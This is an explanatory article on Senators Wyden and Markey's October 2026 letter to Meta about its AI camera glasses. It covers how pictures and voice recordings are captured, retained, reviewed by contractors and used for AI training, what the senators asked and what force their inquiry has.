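# The Wyden and Markey Letter to Meta on AI Glasses and Privacy

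## What are Meta's AI glasses, and what can they record?

On 29 October 2026, two Democratic US senators, Ron Wyden of Oregon and Edward Markey of Massachusetts, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. They asked how Meta protects users of its camera glasses and the people around them, and whether it keeps the images and trains artificial intelligence on them. The senators called the glasses "a product tailor-made for invading the privacy of its users and bystanders". *Senators Launch Inquiry Into Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'* (Yildirim, 2026) quotes this description and the glasses' online nickname.

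Meta's AI glasses look like ordinary spectacles or sunglasses, with a microphone, small speakers and a voice assistant in the frame. Most models also have a camera. Meta develops them with EssilorLuxottica, the Franco-Italian eyewear company that owns Ray-Ban and Oakley, and many carry one of those brand names. The wearer is the person who owns or uses a pair, such as a cyclist who films a ride through town. A bystander is anyone else the glasses record, such as a pedestrian who crosses in front of the bicycle. Unlike the cyclist, the pedestrian has not bought the glasses or accepted Meta's terms.

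### The camera, the microphones and the link to Meta

The camera sits in the front of the frame, beside the eye, and takes photos and video. The second-generation Ray-Ban Meta records in what Meta calls 3K Ultra HD. The more expensive Meta Ray-Ban Display has a 12-megapixel camera, according to Thurrott's *Meta Announces New Ray-Ban Display AI Glasses With Neural Band*. Its wearer can also make video calls.

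A small capture light on the front of the frame comes on when the camera is recording, to warn bystanders. Some wearers have covered or disabled it, and in August 2026 Meta announced an update that stops the glasses from recording when something blocks the light. Kashif (2026), in *Meta Releases New 'Audio-Only' Glasses To Combat Privacy Concerns*, reports that Meta is extending this kind of protection to its older models.

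The microphones pick up spoken commands, the wearer's side of a phone call and the sound on a video. For live translation, they also pick up the other person's speech, so the glasses can receive a bystander's voice while the camera is off. The wearer may not know when the microphones are recording. In October 2026, owners complained on online forums that their glasses had recorded some of their conversations without their consent after a software update. Meta told Gizmodo that it had fixed the problem but did not say what had caused it.

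Besides the recordings a wearer makes on purpose, the glasses' sensors and operating system generate data "continuously and in real-time" about the glasses' performance, their use and the environment they operate in, according to the *Meta AI Glasses Disclosure* (Meta, 2025). The formats it lists include numbers, timestamps, text and audio files. The amount of data depends on which apps and features the wearer is using.

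This data can be stored on the glasses, the wearer's phone and Meta's servers. The glasses are largely an accessory to the phone. The wearer pairs the two through a companion app, and even the Display model, which can show messages and walking directions in the lens, needs a connected phone.

Meta's disclosure does not assign each function to one of the three places, so any division is rough. The frame has the camera and storage needed to take a photograph or video clip, and the phone can then hold the file. Playing music or taking a call needs the phone. Since June 2026 the assistant has run on Muse Spark, an AI model that Meta (2026) built for its own products and says is better at understanding what the wearer is seeing. Models of this kind normally run in data centres, because a 50-gram frame has neither the battery nor the processor for them.

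The visual AI feature therefore matters most to the senators. It sends what the camera sees to Meta's AI, which answers the wearer's question about it. For example, when a tourist looks at a menu in Portuguese and asks what the third dish is, the glasses take a picture, send it to Meta's AI, and speak the answer in the tourist's ear. If a waiter is standing behind the menu, the picture sent to Meta includes the waiter. An ordinary photo of the waiter, taken with the same camera, might go no further than the tourist's phone. The waiter cannot tell which kind of picture is being taken, because the capture light shows that the camera is on but not where the picture is going.

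### From Ray-Ban Stories to glasses without a camera

Meta and EssilorLuxottica launched their first smart glasses, Ray-Ban Stories, in 2021. The successor, Ray-Ban Meta, went on sale in October 2023 and found a mass market. In September 2025, Meta released a second generation of Ray-Ban Meta, with up to twice the battery life and a starting price of $379, and the Ray-Ban Display, priced at $799. The Display comes with a wristband that lets the wearer control the glasses and take photographs with small finger movements, which gives bystanders one less cue that they are being photographed.

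In June 2026 Meta put its own name on the frames for the first time with Meta Glasses, priced from $299. The largest refresh so far followed on 23 September 2026. *Meta launches audio-only glasses and Gen 3 Ray-Ban with slimmer designs* (Schoon, 2026) reports that Meta introduced a slimmer third-generation Ray-Ban Meta with longer battery life, an entry-level model at about $250 and a line with no camera.

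Ray-Ban Meta Audio is the company's first line of smart glasses without a camera, according to Campbell (2026), in *Meta announces Ray-Ban Meta Audio, its first smart glasses without a camera*. Gangwar (2026), in *Meta's newest smart glasses ditch the camera to avoid the 'pervert-glasses' tag*, reports that they start at $349, go on sale on 13 October, and offer 12 hours of listening on a charge. They weigh 43 grams, compared with 51.5 to 53.8 for the models with cameras. The claim that Meta removed the camera to avoid the "pervert-glasses" label is Gangwar's interpretation, though a common one in the coverage. The lower weight and longer listening time are also selling points.

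Meta still sells its camera glasses alongside the audio model, which has no camera and costs about $100 more than the cheapest camera pair. At the same event, Meta also announced Muse Charm, a keychain-sized device for talking to its assistant. Gangwar thinks the device also has a camera.

### How many people wear them

The most reliable sales figures come from the manufacturer, EssilorLuxottica. In February 2025 it announced that it had sold two million pairs of Ray-Ban Meta since late 2023, according to Road to VR's *Meta Sold Over 7 Million Smart Glasses Last Year*. EssilorLuxottica's *Q4/FY 2025 Results* (2026) reports sales of more than seven million AI glasses in 2025 alone. UploadVR's *Meta & EssilorLuxottica Sold 7 Million Smart Glasses In 2025* adds the two figures to get a total of around nine million. This counts the first weeks of 2025 twice, but the total is still roughly right.

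Only estimates are available for 2026, and they are hard to reconcile. The research firm Omdia counted 4.2 million AI glasses shipped worldwide in the first half of the year, more than double the number a year earlier, and over 80% of them were Meta's (Telecompaper, *Over 4 mln AI glasses ship in H1*). Its competitor Counterpoint measured growth of 263% over the same period, to more than three and a half times the earlier level. Horne (2026), in *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year*, reports that Counterpoint attributes 94% of glasses without a display to Meta, and that these make up 96% of the market.

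The gap is too wide for rounding to explain. If Omdia is right, worldwide shipments were at most 2.1 million pairs in the first half of 2025, so about five million of EssilorLuxottica's seven million must have sold in the second half. The 4.2 million pairs of early 2026 would then be a drop from the previous six months, but Counterpoint found a 22% rise over those six months in glasses without a display. Perhaps the two firms disagree on which products count, or on when a pair counts as shipped. Both firms' figures make Meta the dominant seller by a long way, and that conclusion seems safe. On Omdia's count, Meta's total since October 2023 would have reached roughly 12 million by the middle of 2026, though nobody outside the companies knows how many of those pairs are in use.

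More recent signs point to slower growth. EssilorLuxottica's third-quarter release, *Chiffre d'affaires T3* (2026), reports that wearables revenue rose 20% at constant exchange rates. That figure includes the company's Nuance hearing glasses, and the release doesn't give the number of units. In a story published by KSL as *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*, Reuters reported that sales of the Ray-Ban glasses made with Meta had slowed from earlier in the year. Analysts told Reuters that investors were worried about privacy as well as sales. Google was due to launch its own AI glasses by the end of 2026.

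### Glasses and phones

Almost everyone already carries a phone with a camera, a microphone and an internet connection, and many people use theirs to ask an AI about what is in front of them. Meta has long compared its glasses to phones. Cole (2026), in *Senators Demand Meta Answer for 'Pervert Glasses' Following 404 Media Investigation*, rejects the comparison, writing that the company has "played dumb" about the difference between an iPhone and something people wear on their faces. But the comparison has some merit. A determined person can film a stranger with a phone held at the hip, and most phones have no light on the back to warn the stranger. In that one respect, the glasses are designed to give more warning than a phone.

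The opposing argument is that filming with glasses is harder to notice than filming with a phone. To film with a phone, most people take it out, raise it and point it, and anyone nearby can see this and turn away or object. Someone wearing the glasses can aim the camera just by looking at a person. Because the camera is already at eye level, it can film a face during ordinary conversation, even while the wearer's hands are busy with something else.

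Bystanders may also fail to notice the camera. Senator Edward Markey's office (2026), in *Urge transparency from Meta on its plan to integrate technology*, described smart glasses as "often indistinguishable from regular glasses". It was writing about an earlier letter to Zuckerberg, which Markey, Wyden and Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon sent on 17 March 2026 about Meta's plans for facial recognition. The likeness is deliberate, since few people would buy Ray-Bans that looked different from ordinary ones.

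Glasses also stay on the face, while a phone spends much of the day in a pocket. Senator Jeff Merkley's office wrote in *Wyden, Merkley Demand Transparency from Meta on Facial Recognition Technology* that a wearer passes "hundreds, if not thousands" of people in a day. The senators were referring to faces that the glasses might one day scan. In normal use, the camera works when the wearer tells it to, so passing someone does not mean recording them. Still, Meta encourages all-day wear. It sells a line of Ray-Ban Meta glasses built for prescription lenses, advertises them for "All-Day Comfort", and points out that billions of people need glasses or contact lenses to see. Someone who needs the lenses cannot take the glasses off at the door of a changing room or a doctor's surgery as easily as they could put away a phone.

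The same features also benefit wearers. Meta markets the glasses on their hands-free camera, assistant, real-time translation and speakers that don't block outside sound. A parent can film a child's first steps while holding out both arms. Blind people could gain more, because the assistant can read a label or bus number aloud or describe a closed door, and a blind person may have a cane in one hand and no easy way to aim a phone. Even the three senators granted in March that facial recognition, the function they most distrusted, "may offer real benefits for blind and visually impaired users". Banning cameras in glasses would therefore deprive some people of substantial benefits, and it would not settle what Meta does with pictures once it has them.

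### What can happen to a picture

Suppose the tourist's question about the menu reaches Meta and the assistant gets the dish wrong. The exchange is over in seconds, but the picture may still be useful to the company. Retention means keeping the picture after the assistant has answered. In the October letter, which Cole quotes at length, the senators object to retention partly because each extra month gives somebody more time to leak or misuse the image.

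One reason to keep the picture is to train an AI model, which means adjusting the model using many examples. These can be images, video or speech. A model trained on a hundred thousand photographs of menus, each paired with a correct reading, will make fewer mistakes when reading a new menu.

People usually have to supply the correct readings, in a process called human review. They view recordings and label what is in them or check the AI's answers. A reviewer might draw a box around a menu and type "menu", or mark the assistant's translation as wrong. The industry also calls this work annotation, and companies often give it to contractors. In March 2026 Swedish journalists reported that workers in Kenya were annotating footage from Meta's glasses, some of it sexual or violent.

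The October letter is mostly about intimate imagery, meaning pictures or video of nudity, sexual activity or similar private moments. A clip of someone undressing is intimate imagery even if a partner filmed it by accident after forgetting to take the glasses off. It is nonconsensual if the person shown did not agree to be recorded or did not agree to the clip being shared. Those are separate agreements, since someone may be happy for a partner to have the clip without imagining that a stranger would be paid to label it.

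## What did Wyden and Markey ask, and must Meta answer?

Wyden and Markey's letter to Zuckerberg covers both how private moments end up in front of the camera and what Meta does with the pictures afterwards. Yildirim reports that the senators sent it on Thursday 29 October, and the copy on Wyden's Senate website has that date in its file name. Law360's *Meta Faces Senate Inquiry Over AI Glasses Privacy Risks* also has them opening their investigation on Thursday. Cole, who writes for the technology news site 404 Media, says they sent the letter on Wednesday, but her story went online at six on Thursday morning, so the senators had probably given 404 Media an early copy.

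The senators gave Meta about four weeks to reply. *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks* (Mangalam, 2026) gives the deadline as 25 November, the day before Thanksgiving. No law required Meta to meet it, and no reply had become public by 5 December.

### The senators' argument

The senators write that Meta identified risks to bystanders' privacy and to "vulnerable populations" before it launched its first glasses in 2021, and went ahead anyway. This is less damning than it sounds, because a careful company looks for risks before a launch, and Meta fitted a capture light to its first model. The charge holds only if Meta did too little about the risks it found. To show that, the senators rely on what happened once people were wearing the glasses.

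The senators cite 404 Media's October 2025 investigation into men who filmed and harassed massage parlour workers, and mention the reports that contractors saw intimate footage. The men in the massage parlours filmed deliberately, and Meta supplied the camera and, through Instagram, the audience. In the footage contractors saw, the wearer may also be a victim. Yildirim reports that people now suing Meta claim they often did not know their glasses had captured such moments. This is why the senators write about the privacy of users as well as bystanders.

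The senators then turn to Meta's own conduct, citing company disclosures under which images that pass through the visual AI feature "may be retained and used to train AI systems", with help from human reviewers. This is the firmest part of the letter, since Meta wrote the disclosures. But "may" only describes a permission, so the wording would be accurate whether Meta kept every picture or one in ten million.

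The last step concerns consent. Suppose a man wearing the glasses holds up a bottle in the bathroom and asks the assistant whether it is shampoo, while his wife is getting out of the shower in the background. Meta receives a picture with her in it. She may not know that he asked a question, and she has never agreed to help train an AI. The senators hold that if Meta uses the picture for AI development, it has already invaded her privacy, even if the picture never leaks. Storing it for that purpose adds the risk of a leak. The two harms need different remedies, because deleting the picture after a month would reduce the risk of a leak but would not help her if a reviewer had opened it in the first week.

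The limits of this reasoning are less clear. The senators write that a lack of consent is "inherently the case for most bystanders", which applies to the waiter behind the menu as much as to the woman in the bathroom. If lack of consent alone makes AI training an invasion of privacy, Meta could train on almost nothing that its glasses record in public. But Meta could meet the objection by removing intimate pictures and training on the rest if the invasion depends on nudity or sex.

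The senators' wording is about intimate imagery, so the narrower reading is safer. Even that would be awkward to carry out, because software that detects nudity is trained on images that people have to look at and label, though Meta could use pictures of people who had agreed to it.

### When may a stranger look?

Wyden and Markey accept human review when it serves to "fulfill a service knowingly requested by the person depicted", but they object to strangers looking at unsuspecting people's intimate moments to train an AI.

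A blind person wearing the glasses might call a sighted volunteer and ask whether a cut on their arm looks infected. The volunteer is a stranger, but the wearer has asked a person to look. If the wearer instead asks Meta's AI, a contractor might open the picture a month later to grade the answer. The contractor sees only what the volunteer would have seen, but the wearer expected a machine to look, and the contractor's work improves Meta's next model without helping the wearer treat the cut. On the senators' account, those differences make it objectionable for the contractor to look.

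Read literally, the senators' exception covers little beyond the wearer's own body, seen directly or in a mirror, and people who have joined in the request. The camera points away from the wearer, so the person who asks for the service is seldom the person in the picture. If the wearer asks about a friend's arm, the friend has to be part of the request, and someone walking past in the background has requested nothing. The senators may not have meant the exception so strictly, since they were drawing a contrast in a letter, not drafting a statute.

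Meta could also argue that improving the assistant is part of the service its customers ask for, since the tourist who got a wrong answer about one menu may get a right one about the next. The senators would presumably point to the word "knowingly" and reply that a wearer who does not realise that people may look has not requested this. Meta's argument therefore depends a good deal on how clearly it tells wearers about human review, though even a clear notice does not reach bystanders.

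### What the senators want to know

In *Senators are looking into 'serious privacy risks' with Meta's AI glasses*, Dent (2026) summarizes the letter as asking Meta to explain how it is reducing the glasses' privacy risks, but the letter's questions are more specific.

The senators ask whether Meta carried out detailed human rights due diligence and safety testing before the launch, and how it evaluated the risks to privacy. Human rights due diligence is a process that the United Nations set out for companies in 2011. A company works out whom its business could harm, acts to prevent the harm, checks whether the action worked and reports on it. Meta (then called Facebook) committed to the UN standard in the human rights policy it adopted in March 2021, about six months before Ray-Ban Stories went on sale, so the senators are asking whether it did something it had promised to do.

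They also ask whether Meta specifically evaluated the glasses' potential for "voyeurism, nonconsensual intimate image capture, or similar privacy invasions". If Meta did only a general privacy assessment, it could answer yes to the question about due diligence but would have to answer no to this one. A general assessment might list "bystander privacy" as a risk and test whether people in a café notice the capture light, without considering what someone would do to keep them from noticing.

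The senators ask what safeguards, if any, Meta has to prevent the nonconsensual "capture, disclosure, or processing" of intimate imagery. These happen in different places, so a safeguard against one may do nothing to prevent another. The capture light can discourage someone from filming a stranger in a changing room, but it doesn't affect whether the video later appears on Instagram or whether Meta's AI analyses a picture the wearer took by accident.

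The senators ask what imagery Meta uses for training. A useful answer would have to distinguish the pictures that accompany a question to the assistant from the ordinary photos and videos that a wearer takes. It would also have to say whether Meta removes intimate pictures before a reviewer sees them or only after a reviewer has found them. Meta could truthfully answer that it uses "images from visual AI features", but this would tell the senators nothing they couldn't already learn from the disclosures.

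They also ask whether people can have Meta delete the data that its glasses captured about them, including biometric data (body measurements that can identify a person, such as the geometry of a face). For a wearer this is fairly simple, because Meta can look up the wearer's account. A bystander has no account connected to the picture and usually doesn't know the wearer's name. To find every picture of the waiter, Meta would have to search its stored images using facial recognition, the technology that worried the same two senators in March. Otherwise, the waiter would have to supply a time and place, which few people could do if they were filmed without noticing. Deleting a picture may also have no effect on a model that was already trained on it.

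Cole mentions several further questions about the safety and design of the glasses.

The senators state some things as fact and ask about others. They state that Meta identified the risks before the 2021 launch and that its disclosures allow retention and training. They are more careful about the contractors, referring to the "reported" disclosure of intimate footage, so their evidence comes from journalists, not from their own investigation. They ask which images Meta trains on and what testing it did because they do not know. In the passages that Cole and Yildirim quote, the senators accuse Meta of invading people's privacy and exploiting them for profit, but not of breaking any particular law.

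### What force the letter has

The inquiry comes from two senators, not from the Senate or any of its committees, although Law360 calls it a "Senate Inquiry" in its headline. Any member of Congress can write to a company, ask questions and set a deadline. The company can ignore the letter without breaking the law.

Both men have long records on privacy. Wyden has been in the Senate since 1996 and is the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee. He also sits on the Intelligence Committee, where he has persistently criticised government surveillance. As a member of the House, Markey wrote the 1998 law that limits what websites may collect from children under 13. According to his office, he sits on the Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee, which deals with consumer protection and oversees the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that polices companies' privacy promises.

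Neither senator can make Meta answer. Senate rules let standing committees, but not individual members, issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. The majority party chairs the committees, and Republicans have held the majority since January 2025. Ted Cruz of Texas chairs the Commerce Committee. Under its rules, he can issue a subpoena if the senior Democrat does not object; otherwise, a majority of the committee must vote for it. Markey can ask for a subpoena, but he would need Cruz or several Republicans to agree.

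The threat of a subpoena is sometimes enough to get executives to testify. In October 2020 the same committee voted to authorise subpoenas for Zuckerberg and the heads of Google and Twitter, and all three agreed to testify before the committee issued any. If a company refuses to comply with a subpoena, the committee has to go to the full Senate, which can refer the case for criminal prosecution or sue for a court order. This can take months. The classified advertising site Backpage refused to comply with a subpoena that a Senate subcommittee issued in October 2015. The Senate voted 96 to 0 to take its chief executive to court, and a judge ordered him to comply in August 2016, ten months after the subpoena.

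Even a committee chairman may not get full answers from Meta. Chuck Grassley of Iowa, the Republican chairman of the Judiciary Committee, wrote to Meta in April 2025 about a whistleblower's allegation that the company had targeted advertisements at teenagers based on their emotional state. In a later letter, Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley complained that Meta had still not fully answered the chairman's questions and document requests. All three are Republicans, so distrust of Meta crosses party lines. A Republican chair could in principle take up the glasses too, though only Wyden and Markey, both Democrats, signed the October letter.

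Meta may also risk less by misleading two senators than by misleading a committee. The federal law against false statements covers investigations that a committee or another congressional body has authorised. It is doubtful whether the law covers a reply to two individual members.

### Why Meta might answer anyway

Companies often answer such letters because senators vote on the laws that govern them and silence brings bad press. In November 2024, Meta replied to a letter from five senators, including Wyden. The following year, Luján, Rosen and Heinrich (2025) quoted that reply back to Meta when asking about posts it had since stopped removing. They included Meta's statement that its automated systems "flag and remove content that violates our policies". Even a bland written answer can therefore be useful, because people can later compare it with what the company does.

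Meta also has a legal reason to say as little as possible about the glasses. Cole reports that more than 70 people have sued the company, claiming that workers it hired to label data saw their intimate images. Their lawyers could use any details Meta gave the senators about which pictures reach reviewers, and a reassuring answer could hurt Meta if documents later contradicted it.

The lawsuit may produce more information than the letter. If it gets far enough, the court can order Meta to hand over internal records and make its employees testify under oath. The FTC also has some power of this kind. Under an order that took effect in 2020, Meta must review the privacy risks of each new product before releasing it and keep a record of the review, which the agency can ask to see. These records ought to exist for every model of the glasses, and they would largely answer the questions about testing.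 But the order mainly covers the data of Meta's users, so the records may contain less about bystanders.

### What the November elections could change

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 affect the inquiry mainly by deciding who chairs the committees when the new Congress meets in January 2027. In the Senate, the Democrats need 51 seats for a majority, because the Republican vice president, JD Vance, breaks ties. With a majority they would control every committee, and Wyden would be in line to chair Finance. But Finance deals with taxes and trade, so an inquiry into camera glasses would fit better in Commerce, where the senior Democrat is Maria Cantwell of Washington, not Markey.

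A Democratic majority in the House would give neither senator new powers, but it would help them indirectly. Most House committees allow the chair to issue a subpoena without a vote, so a Democratic chair could subpoena Meta for answers to the senators' questions. Meta will still be free to ignore the letter in January unless someone with subpoena power in either chamber decides that the glasses are worth a committee's time.

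### Has Meta replied?

Meta may have replied even though no answer was public by 5 December, ten days after the deadline. Companies usually send their answers to the senators' staff, who decide whether and when to publish them, and companies often ask for more time. The senators would have had good reason to publish a full answer to the question about training, so the lack of one suggests that Meta sent no answer or an incomplete one. This is weak evidence, because only ten days had passed and they included a national holiday.

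Meta does not appear to have commented to the press on the letter either. Yildirim's story includes no comment from the company on the senators' charges.

The senators have also widened their questions about intimate imagery. On 18 November, a week before the deadline, they and Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico wrote to Zuckerberg about advertisements for "nudify" apps, which digitally undress people in photographs. Wyden's office announced the inquiry, which also covers app stores, in *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026).

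The steps Meta took before the letter arrived are the closest it has come to a response so far. In July Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said it would ban people who post smart-glasses videos in which they harass or prank others. The update against blocked capture lights followed in August, and the glasses without a camera in September. Meta could list all of these in reply to the question about safeguards, but they have no bearing on which pictures it uses to train its AI or how a bystander could get one deleted.

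## Does Meta keep what the glasses record and train AI on it?

Meta keeps some of what its glasses record and may train AI on it, depending on what the wearer was doing. An ordinary photo normally stays on the wearer's phone, and Meta says it does not train on such photos. When the wearer asks the assistant about something in view, the picture goes to Meta, which can keep it and use it for training. Meta can do the same with an American wearer's voice.

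The terms vary by country and change often. Meta's (2025) supplement to its general privacy policy sets out the American terms and has been in force since 21 October 2025. A separate American notice on voice recordings took effect on 22 July 2025. Meta (2026) introduced a new British supplement on 12 October 2026, about two weeks before the senators wrote.

### Ordinary photos and videos

The glasses store a new photo until the companion app saves it to the phone's photo collection and deletes it from the glasses, according to Meta's *How media storage works with AI glasses*. The app keeps a temporary copy during the transfer and deletes it soon afterwards. The photo does not have to pass through Meta's servers, but Meta does collect some details about it, such as when the wearer took it and whether it is a photo or a video.

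Meta gets the picture itself if the wearer posts it to Facebook or Instagram, gives it to the assistant or has switched on a setting called cloud media. Some functions, such as sending a photo to a friend by voice command, need that setting. Meta keeps cloud media for 30 days and then deletes it, according to Meta's *Learn more about cloud media on AI glasses*. The wearer can turn the setting off at any time. Deleting a picture from the app's gallery removes it from the cloud and the phone.

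Meta's clearest statement about training on these pictures is in *Privacy on Meta AI glasses*, a set of questions and answers for shop staff on the website of the retailer Sunglass Hut. There Meta says that it does not use the photos and videos in a phone's gallery to develop its AI, even if the wearer took them by voice command. Its spokesperson Albert Aydin gave The Verge a similar assurance in 2025, as The Decoder reported. Turning on cloud media makes no difference to this, Meta says in Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?*

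The American supplement is less exact. It lets Meta use a person's photos and videos to improve its AI models "when you use the Meta AI service". A wearer who says "Hey Meta, take a photo" is using that service, so a lawyer could argue that Meta may use the photo this way. Meta's answer for shop staff rules this out, but Meta could withdraw it without amending its policy.

In the same document, Meta advises staff to acknowledge a customer's worries while "shifting the focus to photo privacy and the bystander LED", its name for the capture light. Meta's terms are also most protective of ordinary photos. The document mentions that contractors sometimes review what people share with the assistant, but a customer might not hear this without asking.

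### Pictures that go with a question

When the tourist asks about the menu, the glasses take a picture that never appears in the phone's gallery. Engadget reports that Meta stores these pictures and that contractors review and label them to train its AI. In the American supplement, Meta reserves the right to use them to improve the assistant "and the models that power it". It may also share them with outside companies, which it lists online.

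Meta wrote in an earlier FAQ that "All photos processed with AI are stored and used to improve Meta products", according to Dark Reading's *Meta's AI-Powered Ray-Bans Portend Privacy Issues*. Meta now says it "may" use them, which could mean that it keeps fewer photos or just that it worded the policy more cautiously. Meta could settle this by telling the senators what share of the photos it stores.

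Meta told Engadget that it filters the data to protect people's privacy and "to help prevent identifying information from being reviewed". It did not say how the filter works, such as whether it blurs faces or removes documents, or how often it fails. Accounts from reviewers in Kenya suggest that it has failed at least sometimes.

Bystanders also get less warning of these pictures than of ordinary photos. Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025) explains that the capture light signals photos and videos that wearers take to keep, while AI features can use the camera with the light off. The exception is the first-generation Ray-Ban Meta of 2023, which turns the light on whenever the camera is in use.

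Meta argues that people would stop noticing a light that blinked during every AI conversation, which is plausible. It also argues that a wearer who wants a menu translated does not intend to save or share a picture of it. That may be true, but Meta can still save the picture.

Wearers have some control over this, but less than before 2025. On 29 April that year, Meta emailed owners about new default settings, according to PetaPixel's *Meta Updates Smart Glasses Policy to Expand AI Data Collection* (2025). The assistant could now use the camera unless the wearer turned off "Hey Meta", the spoken phrase that wakes it. MacRumors' *Meta Now Collects More Data From Ray-Bans to Bolster AI* (2025) reproduces that part of the email. The assistant could take a picture whenever a request called for one, but the change did not keep the camera running all day. Turning off "Hey Meta" only partly restores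 the wearer's control, because the touchpad on the frame can still wake the assistant, according to Android Central's *I protect my privacy while using Meta smart glasses*.

A newer setting, "Store visual data from AI experiences", may do more. Komando (2026), in *Smart glasses may be feeding your face to AI*, tells owners to turn it off in the app. Judging by the name, turning it off would let the assistant answer a question without Meta keeping the picture. Neither Engadget's guide nor the British supplement of October 2026 mentions the setting, so it may be very recent or available only in some places. It is unclear whether turning it off deletes the pictures Meta already has.

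### No time limit for pictures

The American and British supplements set no limit on how long Meta may keep a picture from a visual AI feature. A sentence about retention in Meta's disclosure about the glasses, dated 12 August 2025, sets no fixed limit either: "We decide how long we need Product Data on a case-by-case basis."

But "Product Data" is Meta's name for the data that the glasses' sensors and operating system generate continuously, and the formats Meta lists for it do not include images or video. The list is not exhaustive, so the definition could still cover them, but the list gives little reason to think it does.

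The disclosure's legal background supports the same conclusion. In a companion document about the app, Meta (2025) repeats the wording on retention and gives an address for questions about the EU's Data Act. That law gives people access to the data their connected devices generate, but its preamble excludes content that users record. The disclosure is therefore better evidence about device data, such as battery readings, than about recorded content, such as the tourist's menu.

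Meta's general privacy policy, which the supplements build on, has long contained almost the same formula. Under it, Meta keeps the information it collects for as long as it needs it to provide its products, meet its legal obligations or protect its own or other people's interests. This probably does cover the menu picture. The senators' complaint about retention is strongest here, because the formula leaves Meta to decide what it needs, with no maximum and no test that an outsider could apply. Meta could delete the picture after a week or keep it for five years to train successive models, and either would fit the wording.

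During setup, the app also asks wearers whether they want to share "Additional Data" to help improve Meta's products. Meta explains on its help page that this data mainly concerns how people use the glasses and how well the devices work, and that it does not include photos and videos. Someone who declines might reasonably but mistakenly think that this keeps their pictures out of AI training.

### Voice requests

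According to its *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025), Meta stores American wearers' voice recordings and transcripts by default for up to a year, and uses them to improve its products and train its speech technology. The notice also covers background sound during a request, so a recording may include people who never spoke to the assistant.

Human reviewers listen to some of the recordings. Meta's *Manage your voice activity log for AI glasses* gives the example of a reviewer checking whether the glasses took a photo when the wearer asked for one. Meta alters the pitch of a recording before a reviewer hears it. That may disguise the voice, but it doesn't change the words, including any names or addresses.

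Until April 2025, wearers could stop Meta from storing their recordings. Meta announced the removal of this option in the same email as the change to the camera setting. American wearers now have to delete recordings themselves in the app, either one at a time or all together. According to Engadget's guide, even people who rarely talk to the assistant may be surprised by how many they find.

Under the October 2026 supplement, British wearers can still choose whether Meta stores the audio, and the assistant works either way. This weakens the argument that keeping recordings is part of the service, since Meta provides the same service to British wearers who decline storage. The choice covers only the audio, though. Meta writes that it "will" use the text transcripts to improve its products, including its AI, which is firmer than the "may" it uses for pictures.

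Live translation and captions work differently. The American supplement says that the glasses and the phone app process the conversation, and that the audio is deleted once the wearer has finished. The British supplement also promises deletion, but says the processing may take place on Meta's servers. In Britain, the other person's voice may therefore reach Meta briefly.

### The recording fault of October 2026

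All of these terms assume that the glasses record only when the wearer wants them to. One of the owners who complained in October 2026 wrote on Reddit that three pairs had saved ordinary conversations without the wake phrase. *Big surprise* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the pairs included second- and third-generation models and that the conversations appeared in the Meta AI app as audio and text. The owner said the trouble began after a software update and that a setting called "Respond without Hey Meta" was off at the time. *Meta says it has fixed an issue* (Schoon, 2026) reports that a few other owners described similar episodes, including some who had not enabled the wake phrase.

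The public evidence comes from a few complaints. Keverenge had not reproduced the fault and found no sign that it was widespread. A single defective microphone is an unlikely cause because three pairs were affected, but all three had the same owner, so something in that person's account or phone could have caused the fault.

Meta acknowledged the issue when it replied to Keverenge's questions on the day the story appeared. It wrote, "This issue has been resolved," and said people could review and delete their voice logs at any time. A week later, the company had still not explained the cause, how many people were affected or what had happened to the audio, according to *Meta glasses caught recording conversations without wake phrase* (Arntz, 2026).

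Before that, Meta's support staff had advised the Reddit owner to switch off the microphone and camera permissions, delete the voice history and disable automatic updates, according to TechSpot's *Meta's smart glasses were recording conversations without the wake phrase, company admits* (2026). An owner who followed this advice would have lost most of what makes the glasses useful, and might also have missed the fix if Meta sent it as an update.

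Under Meta's voice notice, if its systems detect that the wearer did not mean to wake the assistant, Meta labels the recording a "false wake" and deletes it within 90 days of detection. If the systems miss the mistake, Meta can keep the recording for up to a year, like any other, and train on it. Meta has not said whether it detected the October recordings as mistakes or kept them out of training. Owners who missed the news would have had no particular reason to check their logs.

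### Live sessions and public posts

A wearer can also start a live AI session, in which the assistant follows the camera's view and the wearer can ask further questions without repeating the wake phrase. Someone might leave a session running for twenty minutes while cooking, and the camera would capture anyone who walked through the kitchen. Meta says in its answers for shop staff that the capture light stays on throughout a live session, unlike for a single question on the newer models. The wearer can review or delete the session's history in the app.

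According to Engadget, Meta stores captures from live sessions, as it does those from single questions, and contractors may review them. Meta's training terms are also the same, again with no stated time limit. A session can give Meta far more material than one question about a menu, much of it unrelated to anything the wearer asked. TechSpot reports that the footage Kenyan contractors described came from this feature.

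A picture posted to Facebook or Instagram falls under those services' rules, whatever device took it. Meta said in September 2023 that it had trained its generative AI on public posts, including photos. So an ordinary photo that Meta would not have used while it stayed on the phone can become training material once the wearer posts it publicly. Meta told shop staff that it does not train generative AI on private messages between friends and family. Public posts also have no fixed retention period, and normally stay up until the person who posted them takes them down.

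A live stream goes straight to Facebook or Instagram, and neither the glasses nor the app keeps a copy when it ends.

Meta told shop staff that in the European Union it has used people's conversations with the assistant to improve its AI since 27 May 2026. The year may be a misprint, because Meta had announced 27 May 2025 as the date it would start training its AI on Europeans' public posts and conversations.

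### A woman in a café

Suppose a man wearing a recent pair of the glasses photographs his friend in a Chicago café, and the photo also captures a woman talking on her phone at the next table. He then turns toward the counter, with her still in view, and asks the assistant what kind of cake is on the stand. While he speaks, the microphone picks up part of her call.

The photo is on his phone, and Meta has a copy only if he uses cloud media, gives the photo to the assistant or posts it. The woman may have seen the light on the glasses. If she asks him to delete the photo and he does so in the app, the copy on his phone and any cloud copy are both deleted. If he has already posted it on Instagram, she can ask him to take it down or report it, but Instagram may find nothing wrong with an ordinary picture of a café.

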